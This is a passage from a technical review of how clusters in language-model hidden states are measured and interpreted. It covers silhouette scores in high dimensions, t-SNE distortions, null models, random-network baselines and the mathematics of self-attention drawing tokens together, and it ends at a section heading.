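where $D_{\max}$ and $D_{\min}$ are the distances from a reference point to the farthest and nearest other points, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. *The Exploitation of Distance Distributions for Clustering* (2021) traces the result to a 1999 theorem by Beyer and colleagues, which covers a broad range of conditions but not data whose distances have several separate peaks.

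Distances between random points in high dimensions tend to be similar because a squared distance is a sum over coordinates, and the random variation in a long sum is small relative to its total. If the coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, two points in 300 dimensions are about $\sqrt{600} \approx 24.5$ apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 such distances, most of them around 25 and none below 20. When distances are this similar, a little noise can change which point is nearest.

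The silhouette can then be close to zero even for groups that are far apart. Suppose two groups differ in one coordinate, where their centres are 10 standard deviations apart, and every other coordinate is noise. In many dimensions the silhouette is approximately

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2d}{2d+100}}$$

The exact silhouette score falls from about 0.82 in two dimensions to 0.07 in 300 and 0.006 in 4,096. The groups remain equally easy to separate, because a boundary halfway between them is always 5 standard deviations from each centre.

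Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same decline in contrast for four kinds of standardised data and calls it a fundamental limitation of similarity measures. Powell is more optimistic, having generated five well-separated groups in 5 to 350 dimensions and tested 24 scores for choosing the number of clusters, including the silhouette. All but one indicated the right number at least as clearly in high dimensions as in low ones.

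Powell's groups, however, had different centres in every coordinate, so each new dimension added separation as well as noise. In the example above, the new dimensions add only noise. The share of the variation that comes from differences between groups therefore matters, not the number of dimensions itself. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) similarly argues that distances can remain informative about the true structure even when they concentrate.

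Powell also found that stray points reduced the scores' accuracy more than extra dimensions did. When he added about two random points per group of 200, only six of the scores still gave the right number of clusters more than 80% of the time in all dimensions, and the silhouette was not among them. With 10% stray points, every score was right less than about 20% of the time.

Comparing the silhouettes of two labellings of the same hidden states can reduce these problems. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same queries in several languages, then scored each layer's hidden states twice, once grouped by language and once by query. Grouping by language scored higher in the early and late layers, and grouping by query scored higher in the middle. Both scores come from the same vectors, so distance concentration alone can't explain why their order changes.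 The comparison also seems to favour language, because each query cluster has many others that could be its nearest, which lowers $b(i)$. This makes the middle-layer result more convincing, but the comparison shows only which labelling fits better, not whether either forms separate clusters.

### What two-dimensional pictures add and remove

Researchers often look for clusters by plotting hidden states on a flat map. The t-SNE method, which Wu and Varshney used, first converts distances into shares of attention to neighbours. For point $i$, the share of point $j$ is

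$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is a scale that the algorithm adjusts to give every point roughly the same effective number of neighbours. (These shares have nothing to do with a transformer's attention weights.) The algorithm then arranges the points on the map so that similar shares computed there match the originals as closely as possible.

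Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change a t-SNE map, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each t-SNE similarity by the same factor. It can still change the silhouette score. If points are 1 apart within groups and 3 apart between them, the silhouette is 0.67. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances makes the distances 31.64 and 31.76, and the silhouette drops to 0.004. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property to prove that any clustered t-SNE map could have come from data with an arbitrarily small silhouette. They also prove that points at almost equal distances from one another can produce any map t-SNE can produce. With 200 such points, changes of about 1% in the squared distances gave very different maps.

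A map can also hide groups. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two well-separated groups in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall average. In high dimensions, the average is about 30% closer to each point than the points are to one another, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the map no longer showed the two groups. The effect was weaker with real text. Adding 220 such points to the embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles halved the map's silhouette for the five news topics.

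These examples are adversarial, and Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers clusters that are sufficiently well separated. The method is insensitive to a constant added to every squared distance, which can help because noise in thousands of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to each one. For the two groups 10 standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions, a t-SNE map could well show the groups clearly even though the silhouette is almost zero. But we can't tell from the map alone whether t-SNE has removed noise or exaggerated a trivial difference.

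UMAP, a similar method, also drew nearly equidistant points in very different ways in Bergam and colleagues' experiments, although a single added point did less damage. ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* uses UMAP and principal component analysis on GPT-2 and LLaMa, and reports a clear separation between attention outputs and feed-forward network outputs. Principal component analysis is safer for a claim of this kind because it projects the points onto a plane, which can bring them closer together but never move them apart. Any gap in the picture is therefore also in the data, though the projection can still hide groups that differ in other directions.

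### Choosing the number of clusters

Rousseeuw suggests trying several numbers of clusters and keeping the one with the highest average silhouette. On a standard test set of 75 points in four visible groups, this correctly gives four. But the score compares each item with another cluster, so it is undefined for a single cluster, and the rule can never give that answer. For the evenly filled line, the silhouette is 0.63 with two equal segments, 0.59 with three, and approaches 0.52 as the number grows. The rule therefore gives two clusters when there are none. Rousseeuw advises considering an alternative to clustering when even the best score is small, but 0.63 would not seem small.

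The number of clusters can depend heavily on the method, as a dispute about the diversity of chatbot answers shows. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. Based partly on a two-dimensional picture, they reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics. They clustered embeddings of the answers (vectors that a separate model computes from the finished text), so the results concern what the models wrote, not their hidden states.

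Schaeffer and colleagues used three methods. The first fits a mixture of round patches on a sphere and penalises extra patches, the second (HDBSCAN) looks for dense regions, and the third (the spectral eigengap) looks for loosely connected parts in a network of near neighbours. They also applied the methods to answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them:

| Method | New answers, range over 12 topics | Original researchers' answers about time |
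|---|---|---|
| Mixture, 128 dimensions | 22–41 | 42 |
| Mixture, 256 dimensions | 20–52 | 44 |
| Dense regions | 6–17 | 5 |
| Neighbour network | 4–23 | 4 |

Every method chose more than two clusters at these settings. The first two principal components accounted for only 25 to 41% of the variance in the new answers and less than 20% in the original ones, so the two-dimensional view had left out most of the variation.

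The results don't establish a correct number of clusters. Mixture models tend to split groups that don't have the assumed shape, while the density method and the neighbour network merge groups at coarse settings. When Schaeffer and colleagues required at least 50 answers per cluster, the density method found two clusters in the original answers. In random samples of 750 of those answers, the density method found two or three clusters, the neighbour network found one to three, and the mixture model still found 16 to 18.

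A language model labelled what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 new answers, 80.5% mentioned a river, 18.4% a sculptor and 13.6% a weaver (some answers offered several metaphors). Of the original answers, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The answers are therefore highly concentrated, as Jiang and colleagues had said, but around one dominant idea with many rare alternatives. A count of clusters, whether 2 or 42, doesn't describe that pattern well.

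### Random partitions as a null model

Structureless data can have a high silhouette score, so a score means little until it is compared with the score of similar data without clusters. A null model provides that comparison, but it has to be a fair one, as *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, September 2026) illustrates. The study examines whether models group problems by topic, such as geometry, or by approach, such as turning constraints into equations and eliminating variables.

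They gave 3,800 problems from five collections to eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. After a model had written a solution, the researchers fed the problem and solution back through it and recorded three numbers for each of many components:

$$A = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}\frac{\lVert h_t\rVert_1}{d},\qquad Q = \left(\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}\frac{\lVert h_t\rVert_2^2}{d}\right)^{1/2},\qquad I = A\cdot\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert_2}{\lVert\theta\rVert_2}$$

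Here $R$ is the set of tokens in the written reasoning, $h_t$ is the component's activation at token $t$, $d$ is the number of coordinates in $h_t$, $\theta$ stands for the component's weights, and $L$ is the model's prediction error on its own solution. $A$ and $Q$ measure the average size of the activations. $I$ multiplies size by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction error is to the component's weights. Together, these numbers form a signature of the solution.

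A signature discards the direction of the hidden state. For example, the activations (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are perpendicular but have the same $A$ and the same $Q$. Clusters of signatures therefore can't show that the hidden states form clusters.

The researchers compressed the signatures to 20 dimensions and ran k-means for each of the 40 combinations of model and collection. They tried 5 to 12 clusters and chose the number with the highest silhouette. For one collection of competition problems, this was five clusters for all eight models. Five was the minimum allowed, so fewer might have scored higher. The mean silhouette over the 40 combinations was 0.204, ranging from 0.123 to 0.323.

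Goudarzi and colleagues first compared each clustering with 200 random partitions that had the same cluster sizes. In all 40 combinations, the real clustering had a higher silhouette than every random partition. They conclude that the signatures contain real cluster structure, but the test is too easy to support that conclusion, because data with no clusters would also pass. K-means forms compact groups, while a random partition scatters each group over the whole dataset. On the evenly filled line, for example, k-means scores 0.63 and a random split scores about 0.

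A better null model would rerun the whole procedure on structureless data. One could draw the same number of signatures from a single normal distribution with the same averages and correlations, compress and cluster them in the same way, choose the number of clusters by the same rule, and repeat this 200 times. We can't predict the result from the score of 0.204 alone, because it depends on how many directions account for most of the signatures' variation. A single normal cloud cut in half has a silhouette of about 0.55 in one dimension, but only about 0.03 in 20 dimensions with equal variance. Real data can also be curved or lopsided without having gaps, so it would be sensible to try more than one structureless shape.

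The study's other two tests provide better evidence because they check what the solutions in each cluster have in common. In one, two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, read the five solutions nearest the centre of each cluster. A cluster passed if at least four of the five shared a specific approach that was more than a restatement of the topic. The models passed 82% and 77% of the 225 clusters, compared with 6% and 11% of 80 control sets drawn at random from other clusters.

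A test like this needs controls. Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, asked 39 people to rate clusters of Twitter biographies. Even randomly assembled clusters got high ratings for the coherence of their most common words, though the biographies all came from people who had tweeted about Donald Trump, so random groups had something in common. Silhouette scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings.

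The controls in the mathematics study were still somewhat too weak. The real sets contained solutions with very similar signatures, whereas the control sets were random mixtures. Even if approach varied smoothly with signature and there were no separate clusters, five neighbouring solutions would share an approach more often than five random ones. A fairer control would take the five nearest neighbours of a randomly chosen solution. The large difference between the real and control sets is good evidence that similar signatures go with similar approaches, but not that the approaches form separate clusters.

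For the last test, the researchers took 50 problems and wrote prompts asking for different valid approaches to each one, along with two paraphrases of each original prompt. They required that the approach prompts fall into two or more clusters for at least half of the problems, and that at least 70% of paraphrases stay in the original prompt's cluster. All eight models met the first criterion, with approach prompts falling into two or more clusters for 60 to 96% of problems. Seven also met the second, but Mistral-7B-Instruct kept only 48% of paraphrases in the original prompt's cluster.

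The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first counts problems and the second counts individual paraphrases. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 72% of paraphrases stayed in the original cluster. If a problem's two paraphrases moved independently, at least one would move for 48% of problems, not far below the 64% for changes of approach. The difference is much clearer for Ministral-8B, where the same calculation gives 33% for paraphrases, compared with 94% for changes of approach. Changing the approach also changes the text of the solution, and the signatures might partly reflect its format, such as the number of equations.

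This test holds the problem constant, so differences between problems can't explain the result. Together with the judges' ratings, it is reasonable evidence that the signatures contain information about the approach. The evidence that models do not organise their reasoning by topic is weaker. When the researchers clustered the text of the solutions instead, 82% of clusters had a topic purity above 0.7, compared with 37% of the signature clusters. But topic could be encoded in the direction of the activations, which the signatures leave out.

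## Comparison with untrained networks and with the input data

Shuffled labels and structureless data show how high a clustering score can get by chance, but not whether training contributed to the score. Reviews that praise a film, for example, share words with one another, so any process that preserves information about words, including a transformer with random weights, can partly separate them from hostile reviews.

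An untrained network can separate the two senses of "bank" in sentences such as "Anna fished from the bank" and "Omar borrowed from the bank", with a different name in each one. If every token has a random vector of the same length, and a single random attention head gives all five tokens a weight of 0.2, then the last three words contribute the same amount to the hidden state at "bank" in every sentence. Sentences with the same verb therefore differ only in the name, while sentences with different verbs differ in both the name and the verb. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so hidden states are about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far apart when the verbs differ. K-means with two clusters can recover the two senses with a purity of 1, and the silhouette is $1 - 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.29$.

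More random layers tend to preserve such differences. Multiplying by a random matrix, scaled to keep lengths the same on average, typically changes squared distances by a fraction of about $\sqrt{2/N}$, or 5% for $N = 768$ dimensions. Each layer also adds its output to its input vector instead of replacing it.

These clusters would disappear if every sentence had a different verb, because with random vectors "fished" is no closer to "swam" than to "borrowed". They might return if the token vectors came from a trained model, in which "fished" and "swam" may already be close.

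### What the input embeddings contain

A model's input embeddings, the vectors in its lookup table, can form meaningful clusters before any layer has processed them. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) clustered the input embeddings of RoBERTa-base and inspected the results by hand. Many clusters contained only adjectives, only verbs or only adverbs. Others contained words with a shared ending such as "-ing", and many seemed to group words by meaning. High part-of-speech purity in a later layer may therefore come mostly from the input embeddings rather than the layers in between.

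Knowing which words occur in a text is useful even if their vectors are random. *No Training Required* (2019) tested sentence encoders with random weights on a range of classification and similarity tasks. Replacing random word vectors with pretrained ones raised the average score by 5.4 points. When all the word vectors were random, pooling 4,096-dimensional vectors worked better than passing the words through either of two random encoders.

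*Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) removes meaning from the embeddings by design, using fixed vectors computed from images of each token's characters. These vectors cluster by token length, because longer tokens produce denser images. The paper concludes that any structure based on meaning must arise in the layers. That seems right for similarities between different words, but the vectors still distinguish one word from another, so clusters of the same repeated word can carry over into later layers.

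For their invented tasks, Wu and Varshney used the embedding of the input token as a baseline. This embedding is the same for every task, so the clusters in higher layers must depend on the instruction. But random attention would also mix in information from the instruction, just as it mixed the verb into the representation of "bank". The poor match early in training, when the weights were still close to random, is better evidence that training produced most of the later match.

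### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it lay in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had run so many statistical tests, without correcting for the number, that some were bound to give positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems and demonstrates one with a BERT whose weights are all random.

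The demonstration uses 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averages the hidden states of each sentence at every layer. Some of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$. With 300 sentences, a correlation as small as 0.113 meets that threshold. If we tested 20 directions in each of 12 layers, we would expect 12 of the 240 tests to meet it by chance. The paper deliberately omits the standard correction for multiple tests, which these correlations are not expected to survive.

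A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences. This result is easier to believe, because "awful" and "wonderful" still have different vectors in a random network. It doesn't show that the network computes sentiment, since the information was already in the words.

To guard against this, the paper proposes a test that compares a trained network with random versions of itself. The researcher chooses a score $T$, which could be probe accuracy or cluster purity, and calculates it for the trained network and for $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights. The p-value is

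$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

For example, if 3 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get $\hat p$ below 0.05 if the trained network scores higher than all of them.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the layers of BERT-base. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did their results differ significantly from those for the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers and a larger sample might have confirmed it.

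For parts of speech in 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than when the baseline was always guessing the most common tag. The other layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the token vectors and remains after they pass through random layers.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45, and random layers reduced it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores. A gap this large in standard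 deviations can still be small in $R^2$, because random networks may all score almost the same. A last layer with an $R^2$ of 0.42, for example, would beat the random layers but predict location less well than the model's own embeddings.

These are all probing results, and clusters might show a larger or smaller advantage over random networks.

### Interpretability scores for random transformers

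Researchers often ask a language model to explain what a group of examples has in common, then score the explanation automatically. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on training. They applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Sparse autoencoders split hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

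For each model they compared five versions:

- the trained model
- the model before training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance in each matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it occurred

The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama-3.1-70B wrote an explanation of each feature from texts that activated it. The model was then given texts with certain tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect judgement.

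In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Published examples from two of the random versions of Pythia-6.9B have scores between 0.65 and 0.97. One feature, active only on "vegetables", scored 0.96. Another was active on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple". Its explanation, polite expressions of gratitude, was clearly wrong but still scored 0.95.

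Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores, both based on superposition. The first is that the input already has this structure and random layers preserve it. If $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ holds a few active features, $D$ their directions and $\varepsilon$ some noise, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The first explanation is that a random network's output keeps the same form as its input, but with new directions. The second is that random networks make their input sparser, so that fewer features account for each vector. In small experiments, autoencoders found sparser descriptions of word vectors after a random feed-forward network had processed them. The researchers found some support for both explanations and leave open which matters more in transformers.

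They also measured how many different tokens activated each feature, using the entropy of its activity over tokens, which is unrelated to attention entropy. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of zero. Features from random networks tended to have low entropy, while entropy in the trained models rose in later layers. Some features of the trained models were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. Training therefore made a difference, but it didn't show up in the average score because single-token features are easy to explain.

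Commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the study, made the same point, noting that Anthropic researchers had run a similar check on a one-layer model in 2023. When the model's weights were random, many features each responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. The researchers concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

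Automatic scores have other weaknesses. They vary considerably with how researchers set up the scoring, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues show in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance in synthetic data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

Clusters have the same problem, because a cluster of one repeated word is very easy to describe. If people or language models find a high share of clusters meaningful, that is therefore weak evidence of learning unless the share is much lower in random networks.

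### Structure that a model never uses

Some interpretability researchers argue that the problem would remain even if every comparison with random networks came out well. Their argument applies to any method that looks at the activations of one layer in isolation, including clustering:

1. The data contain a vast number of statistical relationships, which reflect the processes that produced them.
2. Activations are functions of the data, so many of these relationships carry over to the activations.
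3. A model of limited size can't learn to use all of them.
4. A method that sees only the activations has no information about which relationships later layers use.

It follows that such a method is likely to find features of the activations that are not features of the model's computation.

The standard example is a model that computes some function of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. In the data, every pair $(x, y)$ happens to lie on a complicated curve, but the model does not use this relationship. An analyst who plotted the activations would see the curve and might think it mattered to the computation.

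Suppose half the inputs lie close to (1, 5) and half close to (5, 1), and the model outputs $x + y$. If its hidden state is the pair $(x, y)$, k-means finds two tight, well-separated clusters. Purity is 1 for any label that distinguishes the two halves of the data, and the silhouette is close to 1. But the output is about 6 in both clusters, and moving a hidden state from (1, 5) to (5, 1) would not change it.

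A model's own computation can also produce structure that the model doesn't use. For example, a layer might approximate $x^2$ with a weighted sum of the outputs of ten neurons, each of which responds to a different range of $x$. The next layer uses only the sum, but as $x$ varies, the ten outputs trace a complicated path that an algorithm could divide into clusters.

The most common reply is that researchers can find out which structure matters by looking at its effects on later computation. In the two-cluster example, moving the hidden state from one cluster to the other would show that the output doesn't depend on the difference. Proponents of the argument agree, but say that this supports their point, because the researcher has had to look beyond the activations. They add that a change in the output isn't conclusive either, because a direction close to one the model uses will also affect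 the output.

Other critics say that one layer's activations are still a good place to start, since they contain what later layers need for the prediction. Knowing that a model distinguishes red squares from blue circles could be useful even if the model handles colour and shape separately. The proponents accept that their argument isn't a proof. Its premises make it very likely that some unused structure exists, but don't show how much of what clustering finds is unused. That has to be measured, and the answer may differ between concepts.

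The argument is a strong reason not to infer from clusters alone that a model uses a grouping. It leaves intact the claims that information is present and that activations form groups, since both are true of the model that computes $x + y$.

### The comparisons a clustering study needs

A study that attributes clusters to learning needs several comparisons, because each addresses a different alternative:

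| Comparison | Procedure | What a clear advantage rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Keep the clusters and shuffle the labels | The score comes only from cluster sizes and label frequencies |
| Input embeddings only | Cluster the token vectors, or their average over each text | The embeddings alone are enough |
| Random weights | Repeat the clustering on random versions of the network | The architecture and the words of the text are enough |
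| Partly trained checkpoints | Repeat the clustering at several points in training | The groups are complete after only a little training |
| Matching on word identity | Compare different occurrences of the same word | The groups are just groups of repeated words |

The shuffled-label control is the easiest test to pass. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes sorted prompts into three classes by the state of the evidence they contained. Accuracy was between 69 and 91% across 13 models, and fell to 33% for probes trained on shuffled labels. This shows that the real labels correspond to something in the hidden states. But a classifier that saw only the words might pass the same test, and so might a probe on an untrained network.

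*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a classifier that uses only word counts, weighted so that very common words matter less. A clustering study could similarly cluster the word counts of its texts. For clusters of single tokens, the baseline needs to include the surrounding words. In the sentences about Anna and Omar, the embedding of "bank" carries no information about its sense, but the average embedding over the sentence does.

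*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which relates small language models to recorded brain responses, uses random networks to test whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout. Comparison with a random network that keeps the trained embeddings tests only what the layers learned, while comparison with one whose embeddings are also random tests everything the model learned. A random network with trained embeddings can be a hard baseline to beat. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained only the embeddings and the output matrix, leaving everything between them random, and the models still solved four tasks perfectly. On one of these tasks, modular arithmetic, the embeddings formed circles.

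The scale of the random weights also matters. In Heap and colleagues' study, random networks with the trained model's weight scale resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained model did. Several random networks are better than one, because a single network can have patterns of its own. *Perturbation* (2026) tested whether seven untrained RoBERTa-large models shared a pattern in how strongly changes transferred between 33 items. The average correlation between the models was no higher than expected by chance, since 72% of 10,000 shuffles gave a higher one.

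The dead-salmon paper also suggests rotating the hidden states at random, but this isn't a useful test for clustering based on Euclidean distance. A rotation leaves those distances unchanged, so purity and silhouette scores stay the same.

Comparing checkpoints shows when a grouping appears during training, which a comparison with a single random network can't show. Wu and Varshney's clusters kept improving long after epoch 51, when their early-stopping rule would have ended training. Better clustering therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is getting better at the task.

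Suppose the hidden states in one layer have a purity of 0.85 for part of speech, shuffled labels give 0.40, and the trained embeddings give 0.75. The layer scores 0.45 above chance, but the embeddings account for 0.35 of that, leaving only 0.10 that could come from the layers. If random layers on top of the same embeddings score 0.72, that 0.10 is unlikely to come from the architecture. Comparing occurrences of the same word would then show whether the layers distinguish "walk" as a noun from "walk" as a verb. All these comparisons must use the same number of clusters, chosen in the same way.

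Several findings hold up reasonably well in at least one of these comparisons. Wu and Varshney's task clusters were weak early in training, and parts of speech are easier to read from BERT's middle layers than from random layers. Sakata and colleagues' tests on ambiguous names come close to holding the word constant, and the models did much better on them than fixed word vectors. The evidence for sentiment in BERT without fine-tuning is weaker, at least for averaged hidden states. Many of the cluster studies of BERT don't report a comparison with random weights, so it is hard to say how much of the clusters' match with human categories comes from training.

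Failing a comparison doesn't show that a model lacks a concept. The embeddings are themselves a product of training, so a grouping that is already complete in them may be something the model learned. Passing every comparison doesn't show which explanation of a grouping is correct. The dead-salmon paper points out that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. For example, a grouping by sense might also be a grouping by topic.

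These comparisons address where a grouping comes from, not whether the model uses it. Information about whether a sentence contains "fished" or "borrowed" may reach "bank" in much the same way in a trained model as in an untrained one, but the trained model may still need that information to predict the next word.

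## How self-attention itself pulls tokens together

The random networks in the previous section mostly preserved differences that were already in the words, but attention can also create groups. A head's output is a weighted average over tokens, so adding it to a token's vector tends to move that vector towards the others. Over many layers, this can gather the tokens of a text into clusters regardless of what the text means.

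### Tokens as points on a sphere

*A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) studies this effect in a simplified transformer with a single attention head and no feed-forward network. Every token is a vector of length 1, and so a point on a sphere. This imitates layer normalization, which rescales the hidden states in real transformers. Continuous time $t$ replaces the layer number.

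In the simplest version, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity matrix, so a token's query, key and value are just its own vector. Token $i$ then moves according to

$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j\Big), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_k}}$$

Here $P_{x}(y) = y - (x\cdot y)\,x$ removes the part of the average that points along the token's own vector, which keeps the token on the sphere. The dot product $x_i \cdot x_j$ is the cosine of the angle between two tokens, so nearby tokens get more weight.

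The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharp this preference is. At $\beta = 0$ every token gets the same weight, and at high values a token gives almost all its weight to itself and its closest neighbours. In a real transformer, the sharpness depends on the size of the query and key matrices and on the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

### Two tokens

Suppose a text has only two tokens, at an angle $\theta$. Each gives the other the weight

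$$w = \frac{e^{\beta\cos\theta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{\beta\cos\theta}}$$

and the rest to itself. A token's own vector contributes nothing to its movement, because the projection removes it. The other token's vector contributes a sideways pull of length $w\sin\theta$. Both tokens move, so the angle between them shrinks at the rate $2w\sin\theta$.

At a right angle, $w$ is 0.27 for $\beta = 1$ but only about 0.0001 for $\beta = 9$. Integrating the rate shows that two tokens that start at a right angle come within 1 degree of each other after about 5 units of time for $\beta = 1$, and after about 468 for $\beta = 9$. If we very roughly equate a unit of time with a layer, the tokens with $\beta = 9$ would stay apart even in the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers.

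Tokens that are already fairly close still merge quickly when sharpness is high. With $\beta = 9$, two tokens that start 30 degrees apart come within 1 degree after about 4 units. Distant tokens hardly move while close ones merge, so several separate clusters can appear.

### Eventual merging and long-lived clusters

The movement in this model always increases the quantity

$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}$$

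which mathematicians call the interaction energy. It is highest when all tokens are at the same point. In three or more dimensions, with identity matrices, mathematicians have proved that the tokens converge to a single point for any number of tokens, any $\beta$ and almost every starting arrangement. The exceptions, such as two exactly opposite tokens, have probability zero. On a circle, the proofs cover only $\beta \le 1$ and values that are large compared with the square of the number of tokens.

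Geshkovski and colleagues also prove that, with any query and key matrices and an identity value matrix, tokens that all start in the same hemisphere converge exponentially fast to a single point. The other tokens always pull the one nearest the hemisphere's edge inwards, so none can leave. Random tokens start in one hemisphere with probability 1 if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. With fewer dimensions, the probability is the fraction of two-class labellings of the tokens that a flat boundary through the origin can separate, as given by Cover's theorem.

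These theorems describe what happens after unlimited time. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove that several clusters can last for a very long time first, a state known as metastability. If $n$ tokens start in small, well-separated groups, each group tightens and stays in place for at least

$$T = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}$$

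where $\varepsilon$ measures the size of the groups and $\alpha$ is the largest cosine between nearby positions in different groups. For groups close to right angles, $\alpha$ is near 0, and raising $\beta$ by 1 multiplies this minimum by about 2.7. In one simulation of five tokens on a circle with $\beta = 4$, two groups had formed by about time 9 and lasted until about time 356. The theorem assumes that the tokens are already in groups, so it shows that clusters last but not that scattered tokens form them.

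### Causal masking and the value matrix

In GPT-type models, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. This is called causal masking, and Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet add it to the model in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024). With an identity value matrix, the first token never moves, because it attends only to itself. They prove that for almost all starting positions, all the other tokens converge to it, whatever the query and key matrices are.

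This too can take a very long time. In a simulation of 200 tokens on a circle with $\beta = 64$, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and had hardly moved by time 500. The pull between two tokens is strongest at an angle of about $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ radians, here about 7 degrees, and fades quickly beyond that. A token that starts far from every earlier token therefore stays almost still, and later tokens gather around it. The researchers prove that such tokens stay nearly still for a long time, but not that the later tokens reach them within that time.

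A value matrix other than the identity adds another force. If it stretches one direction $\xi$ more than any other, the first token moves towards $\xi$ or $-\xi$. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that, if the matrix has distinct positive eigenvalues (stretching factors), every later token also ends at one of these two points. In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this under a condition on the query and key matrices. They showed that if the earlier tokens converge to the two points, the next token keeps returning arbitrarily close to those points, except on one exceptional path. They say that trained transformers are unlikely to meet the condition exactly.

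Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, disproved the general conjecture with just two tokens in a plane. The value matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3, and the first token settles at (1, 0). The second can settle at (−0.8, 0.6), about 143 degrees away. There it gives a weight of 2/3 to itself and 1/3 to the first token, so the head's output is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(8,\,0) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-6.4,\,1.8) = (-1.6,\,1.2) = 2\,(-0.8,\,0.6)$$

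This points along the second token's own vector, so the token doesn't move. The position is also stable. If the token drifts towards (−1, 0), its weight on itself falls and the first token pulls it back. If it drifts the other way, its weight on itself rises and the value matrix pushes it back towards (−1, 0). In 20,000 simulations from random starts, 38% ended with the second token at this kind of position.

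Yi also constructs a stable arrangement of three tokens in three directions, at least 90 degrees apart. But Yi proves that a single cluster is the only stable outcome if the value matrix stretches two or more directions equally, and more than all the others. So the number of final clusters depends on all three matrices. Yi adds that the results do not predict how many clusters a given language model forms.

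### Many tokens, random weights and chaos

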